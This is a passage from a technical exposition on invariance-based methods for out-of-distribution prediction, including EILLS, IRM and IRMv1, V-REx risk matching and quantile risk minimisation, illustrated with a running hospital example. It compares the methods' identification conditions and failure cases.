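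The estimation error for that optimum eventually shrinks as fast as it would if the right covariates were known in advance. The rate depends only on the complexity of the invariant relation. If its hardest component is a function of three variables with bounded second derivatives, the error is of order n^(−2/7), up to logarithmic factors. Even far more complicated spurious relations do not change this rate, although they can increase the error in small samples.

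### Causal covariates and merely stable ones

Gu and colleagues also work out which covariates the method finds when the environments are not varied enough to identify the causes. They assume an acyclic causal system without latent confounders, in which the environments may change any covariate's equation but not the equation for Y. Except in degenerate cases, the selected set then consists of:

- the direct causes of Y
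- the children of Y that no intervention has affected, either directly or through another child of Y
- the other parents of those unaffected children.

This set is called the pragmatic direct causes. As environments intervene on more covariates, the set shrinks towards the true direct causes. For the two sets to be equal, the interventions must cover every child of Y that has no other child of Y among its ancestors. Further descendants need no interventions, because the effects of these interventions pass down to them.

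Hospitals B and C show how a stable predictor can differ from a causal one. The test X2 is a child of Y, but its mechanism is the same in both hospitals, so the method keeps it. The resulting predictor, (0.5, 0.5), remains optimal in any new hospital that differs only in its patients' exposures, but it does worse than the causal predictor in hospital A, where the test is cruder.

Gu and colleagues prove this in general. If a new environment intervenes only on covariates that the training environments also disturbed, the conditional mean given the selected set does not change. Under similar non-degeneracy conditions, no other set with an unchanged mean predicts better. For prediction, it therefore matters whether future changes will affect the same covariates as past ones.

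### Why the search is hard

The exact form of EILLS still compares all subsets. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any subset has the same nonzero least-squares coefficients in two environments, even when the covariances are known exactly. No algorithm can therefore always solve this problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false.

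The proof translates a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a regression problem. A 3SAT formula has k clauses, each of which names three true-or-false variables or their negations and requires at least one of the three to hold. Of the eight ways to set the three entries, seven satisfy the clause. The translation works as follows:

1. Create a covariate for each of the seven options in each clause, plus one extra covariate, for a total of 7k + 1.
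2. Make the covariates uncorrelated in the first environment, with covariances that give every selected covariate a coefficient of 1.
3. Choose the covariances in the second environment so that the coefficients are again all 1 only if the subset contains the extra covariate and exactly one option per clause, with no contradictions between options.

A nonempty invariant subset therefore gives a solution to the puzzle, every solution gives such a subset, and there are as many such subsets as solutions. Gu and colleagues use this to show that the problem remains hard even when there is at most one nonempty invariant subset and the identification condition for EILLS holds. It also remains hard for conditional distribution invariance and when each covariate is correlated with only a few others.

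Accepting an approximate answer does not help in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a relative error below d^(−ε) on every problem with d covariates, for any fixed ε > 0. This differs from ordinary sparse regression, where fast methods give reasonable predictions even when finding the exact set of covariates is hard. The result does not imply that the problem is hard on typical data sets.

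### Relaxing the search

Gu and colleagues offer a relaxation that examines only small subsets of covariates. It minimises the pooled squared error plus γ times a weighted sum of the absolute coefficients. Each covariate's weight measures how much predictions vary between environments for the most stable subset of at most k covariates that includes it. A covariate that belongs to an invariant subset of this size gets weight zero, so its coefficient is not penalised.

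The minimiser is the causal parameter if this holds for every direct cause, the EILLS identification condition holds, and γ is large enough. When the direct causes are uncorrelated with each other, k = 1 suffices. When k is at least the number of direct causes, the assumptions are the same as for EILLS, but the search is also as hard.

In the variant with changing noise and k = 1, X1 has weight zero because its slope is 1 in both hospitals, while X2 has a positive weight because its slope changes from 0.33 to 0.89. As γ grows, the solution moves steadily from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). Smaller values of γ therefore give a compromise that keeps some of the predictive value of X2 but relies on it less than pooled least squares does.

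Gu and colleagues tested the relaxation on daily returns of two property stocks, using two 100-day periods as training environments and k = 2. In the worst of four later periods, it explained an average of 13% of the variation in one stock and 5% in the other. Most competing methods did worse than always predicting zero. All methods used a separate 200-day period for tuning, so the result shows some robustness to market changes but does not show that the selected stocks were causes.

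*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* keeps the exact problem but tries to search the subsets more efficiently. Its algorithm discards whole groups of subsets and reports how far the current answer could be from the best one, though it can still take exponential time in the worst case. The method requires equal coefficients and equal errors across environments, so it would reject {X2} in the example with s = 0.5 and s = 2. It would also reject {X1} when the noise in Y changes, losing the main advantage of conditional mean invariance.

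The method can also test a single covariate by searching for the most invariant subset that excludes it. If even this subset shows a clear change between environments, every invariant subset must contain the covariate, so it must be a direct cause.

### Fixed mechanisms with changing noise

In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) instead assume that the functions in the structural equations of all variables stay the same while the noise distributions change. The conditional mean of Y given its causes may then change too. For example, if Y = X1 + noise and the mean of the noise rises from 0 to 2, the equation stays the same but the conditional mean rises by 2.

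This assumption is more permissive about Y's noise than conditional mean invariance, but much stricter about the covariates. EILLS and FAIR-NN allow an environment to replace a covariate's equation, for instance when the test machine breaks and always reports 10. Montagna and Locatello rule this out. They also assume that the system is acyclic, has no latent common causes and satisfies faithfulness, and that the noise terms can be recovered exactly from the observed variables.

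Under these assumptions, they prove that one base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify the whole causal graph, however many variables there are and whatever the shape of the relations. The proof works backwards from variables that cause nothing else:

1. In each environment, take the derivative of the log density with respect to each variable.
2. Subtract each auxiliary environment's derivatives from those of the base environment. The terms that depend only on the fixed equations' distortion of volume cancel.
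3. For each variable, divide one difference by the other. If the variable has no effects, the remaining influence of the equations cancels too, and the ratio depends only on that variable's own noise.
4. Find a variable whose ratio is independent of all the other variables, place it last in the causal order, remove it and repeat.

These ratios are informative only if the noise of every variable changes between environments. The original hospitals A and B don't meet this requirement because the noise in Y is the same in both. In the variant, all three noise terms change, but the method would still need a third hospital.

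In simulations with 3,000 observations per environment, the share of causal links that conflicted with the estimated order was about 0.1 for three variables and 0.3 for 20. Competing methods did no better than a random order, but they were designed for data from a single environment, so the comparison mainly shows the value of having several environments. Montagna and Locatello present the algorithm more as a check on their theory than as a practical tool.

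## One predictor that is optimal in every environment: invariant risk minimisation

Choosing among observed covariates makes little sense when the covariates are pixels. No single pixel shows that a picture contains a cow, so a network has to compute useful features, such as the animal's shape, from many pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the choice of covariates with a learned representation, a function Φ that turns raw inputs into features. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), searches for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

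A representation Φ elicits an invariant predictor if the same classifier w has the lowest risk in every environment among all classifiers applied to Φ(X). "Classifier" here includes the last step of a regression. The predictor formed by applying w to Φ(X) is then a shared optimal predictor. Several predictors can qualify, including trivial ones such as a constant when Y has the same mean in every environment, so IRM selects the one with the lowest total training risk.

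The representation X1 qualifies because the best prediction from X1 is X1 in both hospitals, A and B. The representation that keeps both covariates does not qualify, because the best weights are (0.8, 0.2) in A and (0.5, 0.5) in B.

### The link to conditional means

If the classifier can be any function, it can set its output separately for each value z of the representation, so it minimises the risk by minimising the expected loss at each z. With squared loss, the best output is the expected value of Y given Φ(X) = z. With two classes and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best output is the log odds of the classes given Φ(X) = z, and each value of the log odds corresponds to exactly one mean. For both losses, one classifier is therefore optimal in every environment exactly when the mean of Y given the representation is the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues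 state this equivalence, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves it.

The means only have to agree at values of z that occur in more than one environment. If all exposures were below 5 in hospital A and above 5 in hospital B, a single function could apply A's weights to low exposures and B's weights to high ones, so IRM would not rule out the representation that keeps both covariates.

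Because of the equivalence, the causal predictor satisfies IRM's condition in the same settings where it satisfies conditional mean invariance. But IRM searches over all functions of the covariates instead of all subsets. This makes it usable on images, but also allows more non-causal predictors to satisfy the condition.

### What happens when the classifier is restricted

In practice the classifier is usually linear, and the equivalence then fails. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, give a simple example. Z takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with a symmetric distribution, and Y = Z³ in every environment. Only t, the share of cases in which Z is −2 or 2, varies. The best linear slope is the mean of ZY divided by the mean of Z², which is

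(1 + 15t)/(1 + 3t).

This is 1.92 when t = 0.1 and 3.4 when t = 0.5. An intercept doesn't help, since both means are zero. Y has the same distribution given Z in every environment, yet no linear classifier on Z is optimal in two environments with different t. The problem disappears if the classifier can be nonlinear or if the representation can output Z³.

With a flexible representation, a linear classifier causes the opposite problem: more predictors meet the invariance condition, because each classifier is compared only with other linear ones. For example, if Φ always outputs zero, every linear classifier gives the same prediction, so all of them are optimal among linear classifiers, even if the mean of Y differs between environments. Kamath and colleagues prove that when the representation is unrestricted, every predictor that meets the condition with arbitrary classifiers also meets it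 with linear ones, but not the other way round. Restricting the classifier can therefore harm validity when the representation is also limited, and uniqueness when the representation is flexible.

### Deriving the practical penalty

The IRM objective is hard to optimise because each constraint contains its own optimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues convert it in four steps into IRMv1, a form that suits gradient descent.

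1. **Replace the constraints with a penalty.** An obvious choice is the squared distance between w and each environment's own best classifier. Take Φ = (X1, c·X2) and w = (1, 0). The best classifier in hospital A is (0.8, 0.2/c), so the penalty is 0.04 + 0.04/c². It grows without limit as c approaches zero, yet it is zero at c = 0, the right answer.
2. **Penalise the gradient instead.** For squared loss, one can measure how far w is from satisfying the least-squares equations, which is half the gradient of the risk with respect to w. In the same example, the squared length of this vector is c² in both hospitals, which falls smoothly to zero at the right answer.
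3. **Fix the classifier.** Shrinking Φ and enlarging w by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged but reduces the penalty. Holding w fixed removes this loophole, and Φ can adapt to whatever nonzero value w has.
4. **Set the classifier to the number 1.** Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and the penalty only measures whether multiplying all predictions by a constant would lower the risk.

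IRMv1 therefore minimises the sum over environments of

R(Φ) + λ · (derivative of R(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²,

where R is the risk in that environment. With squared loss, the derivative is twice the average product of the prediction and its error. For a linear predictor, it equals the component of the risk gradient along the coefficient vector, multiplied by that vector's length.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that step 4 loses no generality when the representation and classifier are both linear and the risk is convex. In that case, a coefficient vector comes from some linear representation with a shared optimal classifier exactly when this derivative is zero in every environment. Each environment contributes one quadratic equation, and the solutions can form several separate pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor. Training can therefore give different results from different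 starting points.

### Zero gradient in one direction, or equal gradients in all

For coefficients (a, b) in the running system, with s = a + b, IRMv1's condition is

s(s − 1)v + b²(1 + w) − b = 0,

where w is again the noise variance of X2. Hospitals A and B give two equations with four solutions:

| Coefficients | Error in A | Error in B | Gradient in A | Gradient in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.00 | 5.00 | (−2, −4) | (−8, −10) |
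| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| (0.86, 0.17) | 0.81 | 0.73 | (0.05, −0.28) | (0.22, −1.12) |
| (−0.19, 0.17) | 1.86 | 4.94 | (−2.05, −2.39) | (−8.22, −9.55) |

The predictor (0.86, 0.17) has the lowest training error of the four, so IRMv1 selects it when λ is very large. This predictor relies on the test result X2, and its error rises to 1.25 in the hospital with w = 20, where the causal predictor's error is still 1.

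A more flexible classifier would not help here. All the variables are Gaussian, so in both hospitals the best prediction from the combination 0.86·X1 + 0.17·X2 is that combination itself. This combination therefore satisfies the original definition of IRM, under which it also ranks above the causal predictor. EILLS avoids this mistake because it can only keep or drop X2, and the best weights on the two covariates differ between the hospitals.

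Requiring the whole gradient to be equal across environments is a different condition, and only (1, 0) of the four predictors in the table satisfies it. At (0.86, 0.17), the gradient has no component along the predictor in either hospital, but it is about four times as long in B as in A.

Neither IRM's condition nor equality of gradients implies the other. If the noise terms of X1 and Y have a covariance of 0.5, as in the earlier confounding example, the gradient at the causal predictor is (−1, −3) in both hospitals. Its component along (1, 0) is −1, not zero, so IRM rejects the causal predictor even though the gradients are equal. IRM requires the error to be unrelated to the prediction, whereas equal gradients only require any relation between the error and the covariates to be the same everywhere.

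The failure in the table also depends on which hospitals supply the data. Hospitals A and C differ only in the precision of the test, and with them the only solutions are the zero predictor and the causal predictor. The same is true of the original example from Arjovsky and colleagues, where the noise variances of X1 and Y are both 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. *Against All Likelihood* (2026), a philosophical defence of invariance as a mark of truth, uses that example to argue that pursuing invariance recovers the process that generates the outcome. Invariance does recover it in that example, but with hospitals A and B the same principle leads to the wrong predictor.

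### When the linear version finds the causal predictor

Arjovsky and colleagues give a guarantee for linear models. They assume that Y is a linear function of some variables Z1 plus zero-mean noise independent of Z1. The observed inputs X are a fixed linear mixture of Z1 and other variables Z2, and some linear map recovers Z1 from X. Z2 may depend on Z1 and the noise in any way, and this dependence may change between environments. For example, Z1 could contain the causes of Y and Z2 its effects.

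Let d be the number of inputs and r the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. The environments are in linear general position of degree r if they meet two requirements:

- There are more than d − r + d/r environments.
- For every nonzero vector x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[X·noise], one per environment, span more than d − r dimensions.

The theorem then states that if one linear classifier on a representation of rank r is optimal in all the training environments, it is optimal in all other environments too.

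The vector in the second requirement is half the risk gradient at a predictor whose coefficients differ from the causal ones by x. If a classifier is optimal on the representation, the gradient can only point in directions that the representation discards, which span d − r dimensions. But at any non-causal predictor, the gradients from the different environments span more than d − r dimensions, so only the causal predictor can satisfy this condition in every environment.

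With ten inputs, the theorem requires more than 19 environments if the representation keeps one feature and more than seven if it keeps five. Almost all sets of environments of the required size satisfy the second requirement. In the running system, d = 2 and r = 1, so the theorem requires more than three environments. At (0.86, 0.17), the gradients in A and B are parallel, so they span one dimension, but general position requires two. A and C alone identify the causal predictor, so the theorem's number is sufficient but not always necessary. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that two environments were enough in many of their experiments, but they could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear representations.

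### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, derive an exact threshold for a classification model. Each example has a label of 1 or −1 and two groups of Gaussian features. The label shifts the means of the invariant features by the same amount in every environment, and those of the environmental features, such as the background, by amounts that vary between environments. The input is a function of both groups. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective rather than sampling error.

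When the input is a linear function of the features and there are more environments than environmental features, any nonzero predictor that is optimal in every environment uses only invariant features, apart from degenerate cases. If the environments do not outnumber the environmental features and the shifts are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features is also optimal in every environment. It has lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it.

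Suppose two background features have the same noise variance. The label shifts them by 2 and 1 in the first environment and by 1 and 2 in the second. Each feature's predictive strength differs between the environments, but their sum shifts by 3 in both, so the best weight on the sum is the same. Adding the sum to the invariant features lowers the risk without breaking the constraint. In a new environment with shifts of −2 and −1, the sum points to the wrong class.

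Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor based only on environmental features can meet the IRM condition and make fewer errors than the best invariant predictor in environments where those features are informative enough. In their toy examples, this remained possible until the number of environments was close to the number of environmental features minus the number of invariant features.

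With ten invariant and 100 environmental features, the threshold is 100 environments, compared with 111 in the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues for a representation of rank ten. The gap is much larger for images, because the earlier threshold depends on the total number of input dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold relies on the invariant features and the label having the same joint distribution in every environment. Hospitals A and B violate this assumption because the variance of X1 differs between them, and these two environments are not enough even for a single spurious covariate.

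### The nonlinear failure

For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant during training but is not. They draw a ball around each environment's typical background features so that the balls contain nearly all the training examples. The predictor uses only invariant features inside the balls, but outside them it uses all features, as ERM would.

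The gradient penalty hardly detects this, because very few training examples lie outside the balls. In the simplified version of the theorem, with k environmental features and one choice of ball size, their share is at most exp(−k/8), or about four in a million when k = 100. The number of samples needed to tell this predictor from the truly invariant one grows exponentially with k. If a new environment's background is far enough from all the training backgrounds, nearly every example lies outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the link between background and label is also reversed strongly enough, the predictor misclassifies almost every example.

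This existence proof shows that a small penalty on the training data does not guarantee how a predictor will behave in new environments, but it does not show that training a network would find such a predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM works only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ERM should do about as well. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them.

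### A failure with two bits

Kamath and colleagues show that overlap does not solve every problem, using a model with only four possible inputs. The model simplifies Colored MNIST, a test devised by Arjovsky and colleagues in which a network classifies handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X1, which represents the digit's shape, equals −Y with probability α in every environment, and Y otherwise. X2, which represents the colour, is defined the same way but with a probability β that varies between environments.

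With α = 0.25 and training environments at β = 0.1 and 0.2, IRM finds the invariant predictor, 0.5·X1, even with a scalar classifier. ERM relies mainly on colour and is wrong 90% of the time when β = 0.9.

The result changes when shape is the more reliable signal. The next table shows half the mean squared error for α = 0.1 and training environments at β = 0.2 and 0.25.

| Predictor | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 (new) |
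|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, any classifier | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, scalar classifier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a scalar classifier, which is IRMv1 with an unlimited λ, IRM depends on colour even more than ERM does. When shape and colour both indicate 1, it predicts 0.956, while the true mean at β = 0.2 is 0.946. When shape indicates 1 and colour indicates −1, it predicts 0.294, while the true mean is 0.385. Counting mirror-image inputs, the smaller error affects 74% of cases and the larger one affects 26%. The two errors cancel when weighted by the predictions, so multiplying every prediction by a constant would not help. An unrestricted classifier could correct the two cases separately, which would show that the predictions are not optimal.

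IRMv1 still selects the same wrong predictor when the training data include more environments with β below 0.28. The derivative in its penalty is linear in β, so if it is zero at two values of β, it is zero at all of them. Increasing λ from zero moves the solution steadily from ERM towards this predictor, so a stronger penalty increases the reliance on colour.

When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these probabilities, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM on the new environment, whereas it clearly beat ERM in the original setting. The theoretical failure thus removes IRMv1's advantage in practice, but imperfect optimisation seems to hide some of the failure's effect.

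Exact constraints are also fragile in finite samples. For three environments with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the scalar version finds an invariant predictor. When these probabilities change by at most 0.005, which is similar in size to sampling error, it finds only the zero predictor. A moderate λ is more robust, but there is no established way to choose it without data from the new environment.

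### Invariance that does not extend, or does not decide

A predictor can also be optimal in all the training environments but not in others. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments that varies continuously with a parameter between 0 and 1. Training on all of the infinitely many environments with a parameter below 0.25 is still not enough to identify which predictors are invariant over the whole family, because the way the environments vary with the parameter can change beyond that point.

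A stronger smoothness assumption rules this out. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter, their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. If there are also finitely many possible inputs and outcomes, and the classifier is unrestricted, almost any two environments are enough to identify the predictors that are invariant over the whole family. For scalar classifiers, Kamath and colleagues prove identification only for the case where the training environments fill a region of the parameter space. It is hard to check whether real hospitals or countries vary this smoothly.

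Even if training identifies every invariant predictor, IRM may choose the wrong one. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, the predictors 0.3·X1 and 0.3·X2 are each optimal for their own covariate in every environment. The first always has a loss of 0.47, while the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second predictor, whose worst-case loss is higher. Requiring conditional distribution invariance would not prevent this mistake, because the distribution of Y given X2 is the same in every environment. The second predictor's loss changes because the distribution of X2 changes.

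### Attempts to repair IRM

One response is to remove the restriction on the classifier. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) give each environment its own classifier and predict with the average. Training adjusts each classifier in turn to lower the risk in its own environment. At a Nash equilibrium, where changing one classifier alone cannot lower the risk in its environment, the average must be optimal in every environment, because changing any one classifier could move the average to any classifier in the class. Ahuja and colleagues prove that these equilibria give exactly the shared optimal predictors for any class that is closed under addition and scaling, including many neural networks. This addresses the two-bit failure but not a shortage of environments, since predictors such as (0.86, 0.17) in hospitals A and B are also equilibria.

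Later work by Ahuja and others adds an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation keeps. In the running system, the squared error of any predictor that satisfies IRMv1's condition equals the variance of Y minus the variance of the prediction. The causal predictor has a larger error than (0.86, 0.17), so its predictions vary less. This suggests that a limit on variation would favour the causal predictor, but it would favour the zero predictor even more, so the strength of the limit matters.

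Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, instead match features given the label. They require the average prediction for each value of Y to be the same in every environment, though their practical version compares only the average product of prediction and outcome. For linear predictors, this gives linear equations in place of IRMv1's quadratic ones, so there are no separate false solutions. They prove that this method removes all spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features and these features' average products with the label vary enough. Unlike Rosenfeld and colleagues, they do not assume Gaussian features. In a regression task with synthetic shapes and textures, they report a test risk of 0.46, the same as a model using only the invariant feature. The test risk was 0.62 for IRMv1 with a better optimiser, 1.00 for IRMv1 with the usual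 penalty, and 1.37 for ERM.

The method needs a stronger assumption, that the outcome and the invariant features have the same joint distribution in every environment. The average product of the causal prediction and the outcome is 1 in hospital A and 4 in hospital B, so the method rejects the causal predictor. Every linear predictor has the same average product in A as in C, so comparing those two hospitals excludes nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly warn that matching feature distributions within each class could work on their coloured digits but would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments.

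*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives more precise conditions on how environments must vary, for the case where they differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features. If the differences between these shifts span every spurious direction, the data identify the invariant features. Fewer environments can be enough when the spurious variation has a simpler structure. If the shifts are the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant features.

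The form of the penalty also matters. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse a model in which a feature's weight is the product of two trained parameters. A penalty that is quadratic in these parameters can remove the feature at a finite strength, whereas a quartic penalty only shrinks it. For a feature with signal 1, curvature 1, environmental sensitivity 1 and weight decay 0.1, a quadratic penalty removes the feature at a strength of 9.9, while a quartic penalty of strength 9 reduces its weight from 0.9 to 0.09. A penalty can remove shortcuts and keep stable features if the shortcuts disappear at a lower strength. The analysis treats each feature's sensitivity to the environment as known, but Wang and colleagues note that a finite number of environments cannot determine it uniquely without further assumptions.

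Bai and colleagues supply some of the missing information with pairs of inputs that differ only in ways that should not affect the prediction, such as the same digit in two colours. Their method finds the main directions in which the paired inputs differ, removes those directions from the features and then trains as usual. On a version of the coloured digits, this raised IRMv1's accuracy in the new environment from 60% to 70%. The pairs have to cover every kind of difference the network should ignore. If they differ only in colour, the network can still rely on the background, however many pairs there are.

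## Equal risks: matching the prediction error across environments

Risk invariance compares only one number per environment, the predictor's expected loss, whereas the conditions on conditional distributions and conditional means compare whole functions. This makes risk invariance easy to check for any model, including a large neural network, but it is hard to tell from the expected loss alone why a predictor does well or badly.

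Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, turned the condition into a training method called V-REx, which minimises

sum of the risks + β · variance of the risks

over the training environments. With β = 0 and samples of equal size, this is ERM. As β grows without limit, V-REx selects the lowest equal-risk predictor, the one with the smallest risk among all predictors whose risk is the same in every environment.

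Equalising the risks can mean accepting a higher risk in the easiest environment. Krueger and colleagues justify this by extrapolation. In the running system, the pooled least-squares predictor has an error of 0.84 in hospital A (v = 1, w = 4) and 0.59 in hospital B (v = 4, w = 1). No mixture of A and B gives an error above 0.84, but a new hospital may differ from B more than A does. With v = 0.1 and w = 4.9, the error is 0.91, which is 1.3 times the error in A minus 0.3 times the error in B. A predictor with equal risks in A and B would have that same risk under any such combination. Some combinations don't describe a possible hospital, since weights of 2 and −1 would give a variance v of −2. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation can produce "distributions" with negative probabilities.

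### When the causal predictor has equal risk

With squared loss, the causal predictor's risk is the average variance of Y given its direct causes. This average can differ between environments for two reasons.

The noise in Y may also change between environments. In the earlier variant, its variance is 1 in A and 4 in B, so the causal predictor has risks of 1 and 4. Among predictors with equal risks in both hospitals, (0.5, 0.5) has the lowest risk, 1.25. This is also the pooled least-squares predictor, so matching the risks gives no protection here. The assumption that rules this out, which Krueger and colleagues call domain homoskedasticity, is that Y is equally hard to predict in every environment at any given values of the covariates.

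The noise may also depend on the direct causes. Suppose the variance of Y given X1 is (1 + X1²)/2 in both hospitals, so that severity is harder to predict for patients with extreme exposures. The distribution of Y given X1 is then the same in both, and the causal predictor satisfies conditional distribution invariance. But its risk is (1 + v)/2, which is 1 in A and 2.5 in B, because B has more patients with extreme exposures. Requiring equal risks therefore excludes the causal predictor, and the predictor with the lowest risk among those that remain is about (0.59, 0.41). Krueger and colleagues avoid this problem by also assuming that Y is equally hard to predict at every value of the covariates.

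An invariant conditional distribution therefore does not ensure equal risk. V-REx does not distinguish high risk caused by a poor fit from high risk caused by noise that no predictor could remove, so it may make predictions equally bad in every environment. In simulated linear systems where the noise in Y differed between environments, Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx recovered the causal coefficients poorly, while IRM did well. This problem does not arise with the coloured digits because each label is wrong with the same probability whatever the digit's shape, so a predictor based on shape has equal risk in every environment.

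Equal risk can still be the better goal for somebody who wants reliable predictions rather than causes. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where v and the noise in Y both vary but w stays fixed. The equal-risk predictor is then (0, 1), which repeats the test result. Its error is always w, while the causal predictor's error grows without limit as the noise in Y grows.

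Matching risks can also help when the relation between inputs and outcome never changes. Suppose a model has to label cases as serious or mild without any useful inputs, and that missing a serious case incurs a loss of 3 while a false alarm incurs a loss of 1. If it answers "serious" with probability 0.75, its expected loss is 0.75 for both kinds of case, so its risk does not depend on how common serious cases are. Risk matching needs only two training environments with different shares of serious cases to find this answer, which also has the lowest worst-case risk. ERM would give every case the same label, and the mix of cases in the training data would determine which one. Krueger and colleagues use a similar example to show that V-REx responds to changes in the inputs that IRM ignores.

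### The running system: equal risk on two lines

Return to the original hospitals, where the noise in Y always has variance 1. The risk of the predictor with coefficients (b1, b2) is

(1 − b1 − b2)²v + (1 − b2)² + b2²w.

The risk in B minus the risk in A is 3(1 − b1 − b2)² − 3b2². This is zero when 1 − b1 − b2 equals b2 or −b2, so A and B have equal risk on the lines b1 = 1 − 2b2 and b1 = 1, which cross at the causal predictor (1, 0).

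On both lines the risk is 6b2² − 2b2 + 1, which is lowest at b2 = 1/6. The predictors (1, 1/6) and (2/3, 1/6) therefore have a risk of 5/6 in both hospitals, below the causal predictor's 1. Neither predictor is causal, and in a hospital with v = 1 and w = 20 their risk rises to 1.28.

A stronger penalty does not help. If the variance in the V-REx objective is the mean squared deviation of the two risks, the weight on X2 falls from 0.29 at β = 0 to 1/6 at β = 40, and stays there for every larger β. By then V-REx has equalised the two risks, as intended. Along the two lines the risk depends only on v + w, which is 5 in both hospitals, so these predictors keep the same risk in any hospital where v + w = 5, however far v and w move in opposite directions. The data from A and B give no sign that w could rise while v stays the same.

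The table adds hospital C, with v = w = 1, and a hospital D, with v = 5 and w = 6.

| Training hospitals | Predictors with equal risk | Lowest equal-risk predictor | Its risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | b1 = 1, or b1 = 1 − 2·b2 | (1, 0.17) and (0.67, 0.17) | 0.83 |
| A and C | b2 = 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| B and C | b1 + b2 = 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 |
| A and D | only (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| A, B and C | only (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.00 |

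For hospitals A and D, the difference in risk is 4(1 − b1 − b2)² + 2b2². Both terms have the same sign, so they cannot cancel, and the difference is zero only at the causal predictor. For A and B, the terms have opposite signs and can cancel. Those two hospitals were enough for invariant causal prediction and for EILLS, which compare more than one number per environment.

### Interventions that single out the causal predictor

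Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can identify the causal parameter in a linear model with Gaussian noise and squared loss. They assume homoskedasticity, data that include all direct causes of Y, and environments that intervene only on covariates. The training environments must include three different do-interventions on each covariate, so ten covariates would require 30 environments.

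The number three comes from a quadratic equation. As in the proof for invariant causal prediction, we take a covariate with a wrong coefficient that affects no other covariate with a wrong coefficient, and set it to a value x. The predictor's risk is then a quadratic function of x, which takes any given value at most twice, so three different settings of x cannot all produce the same risk. Krueger and colleagues also have a theorem for nonlinear systems, but it requires equal risks under all possible interventions on the covariates, which is an infinite set of environments.

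Eastwood and colleagues weaken these requirements by also using the chosen predictor's minimality: it has the lowest risk of all predictors whose risk is equal across environments. The causal predictor also has equal risk, so the chosen predictor's risk cannot be higher. They prove that the chosen predictor, which they call the minimal invariant-risk predictor, is causal if only the causal coefficients give a risk that is equal in every environment and no higher than the causal predictor's.

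One special case of this general condition has an undisturbed environment and, for each covariate, an environment that shifts it by a fixed amount z. Shifting a covariate that affects no others raises the risk by z² times the squared error in its coefficient, so equal risks require that coefficient to be correct. The same argument then applies to the remaining covariates, one at a time. Rescaling a covariate's noise works the same way.

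In another special case, only the effects of Y need such shifts. Once the shifts force the coefficients of all effects to zero, the remaining covariates are uncorrelated with the noise in Y, and the causal predictor has the lowest risk among predictors that use only these covariates. The remaining covariates must vary enough for ordinary regression to separate their contributions, but they need no interventions. Hospitals A and C, which differ only in w, are an example. The condition is much easier to satisfy when only the effects need shifts, especially if an analyst already knows that some covariates, such as age, cannot be effects of Y.

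Eastwood and colleagues also state that one do-intervention per covariate is enough if it sets the covariate to a value other than its mean. This seems wrong when Y has more than one effect. Let X1 have variance 0.5, let Y = X1 + noise, and let X2 and X3 each equal Y plus their own noise, where the three noise terms are independent with variance 1. Suppose one environment is undisturbed and three others each set a different covariate to 0.5. The predictor with coefficients −3/13, 8/13 and 8/13 has a risk of 0.81 in all four environments, while the causal predictor's risk is 1. The argument fails because, when one effect is held fixed, the other still carries information about the noise in Y. The three do-interventions per covariate in the theorem of Krueger and colleagues would exclude this predictor.

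### Quantile risk minimisation

Eastwood and colleagues reach the lowest equal-risk predictor differently. They treat environments as random draws from a larger population and minimise the α-quantile of the risk, the level that the risk stays below with probability α in a newly drawn environment. A user can then choose a probability, such as α = 0.9, instead of a penalty strength that has no obvious meaning.

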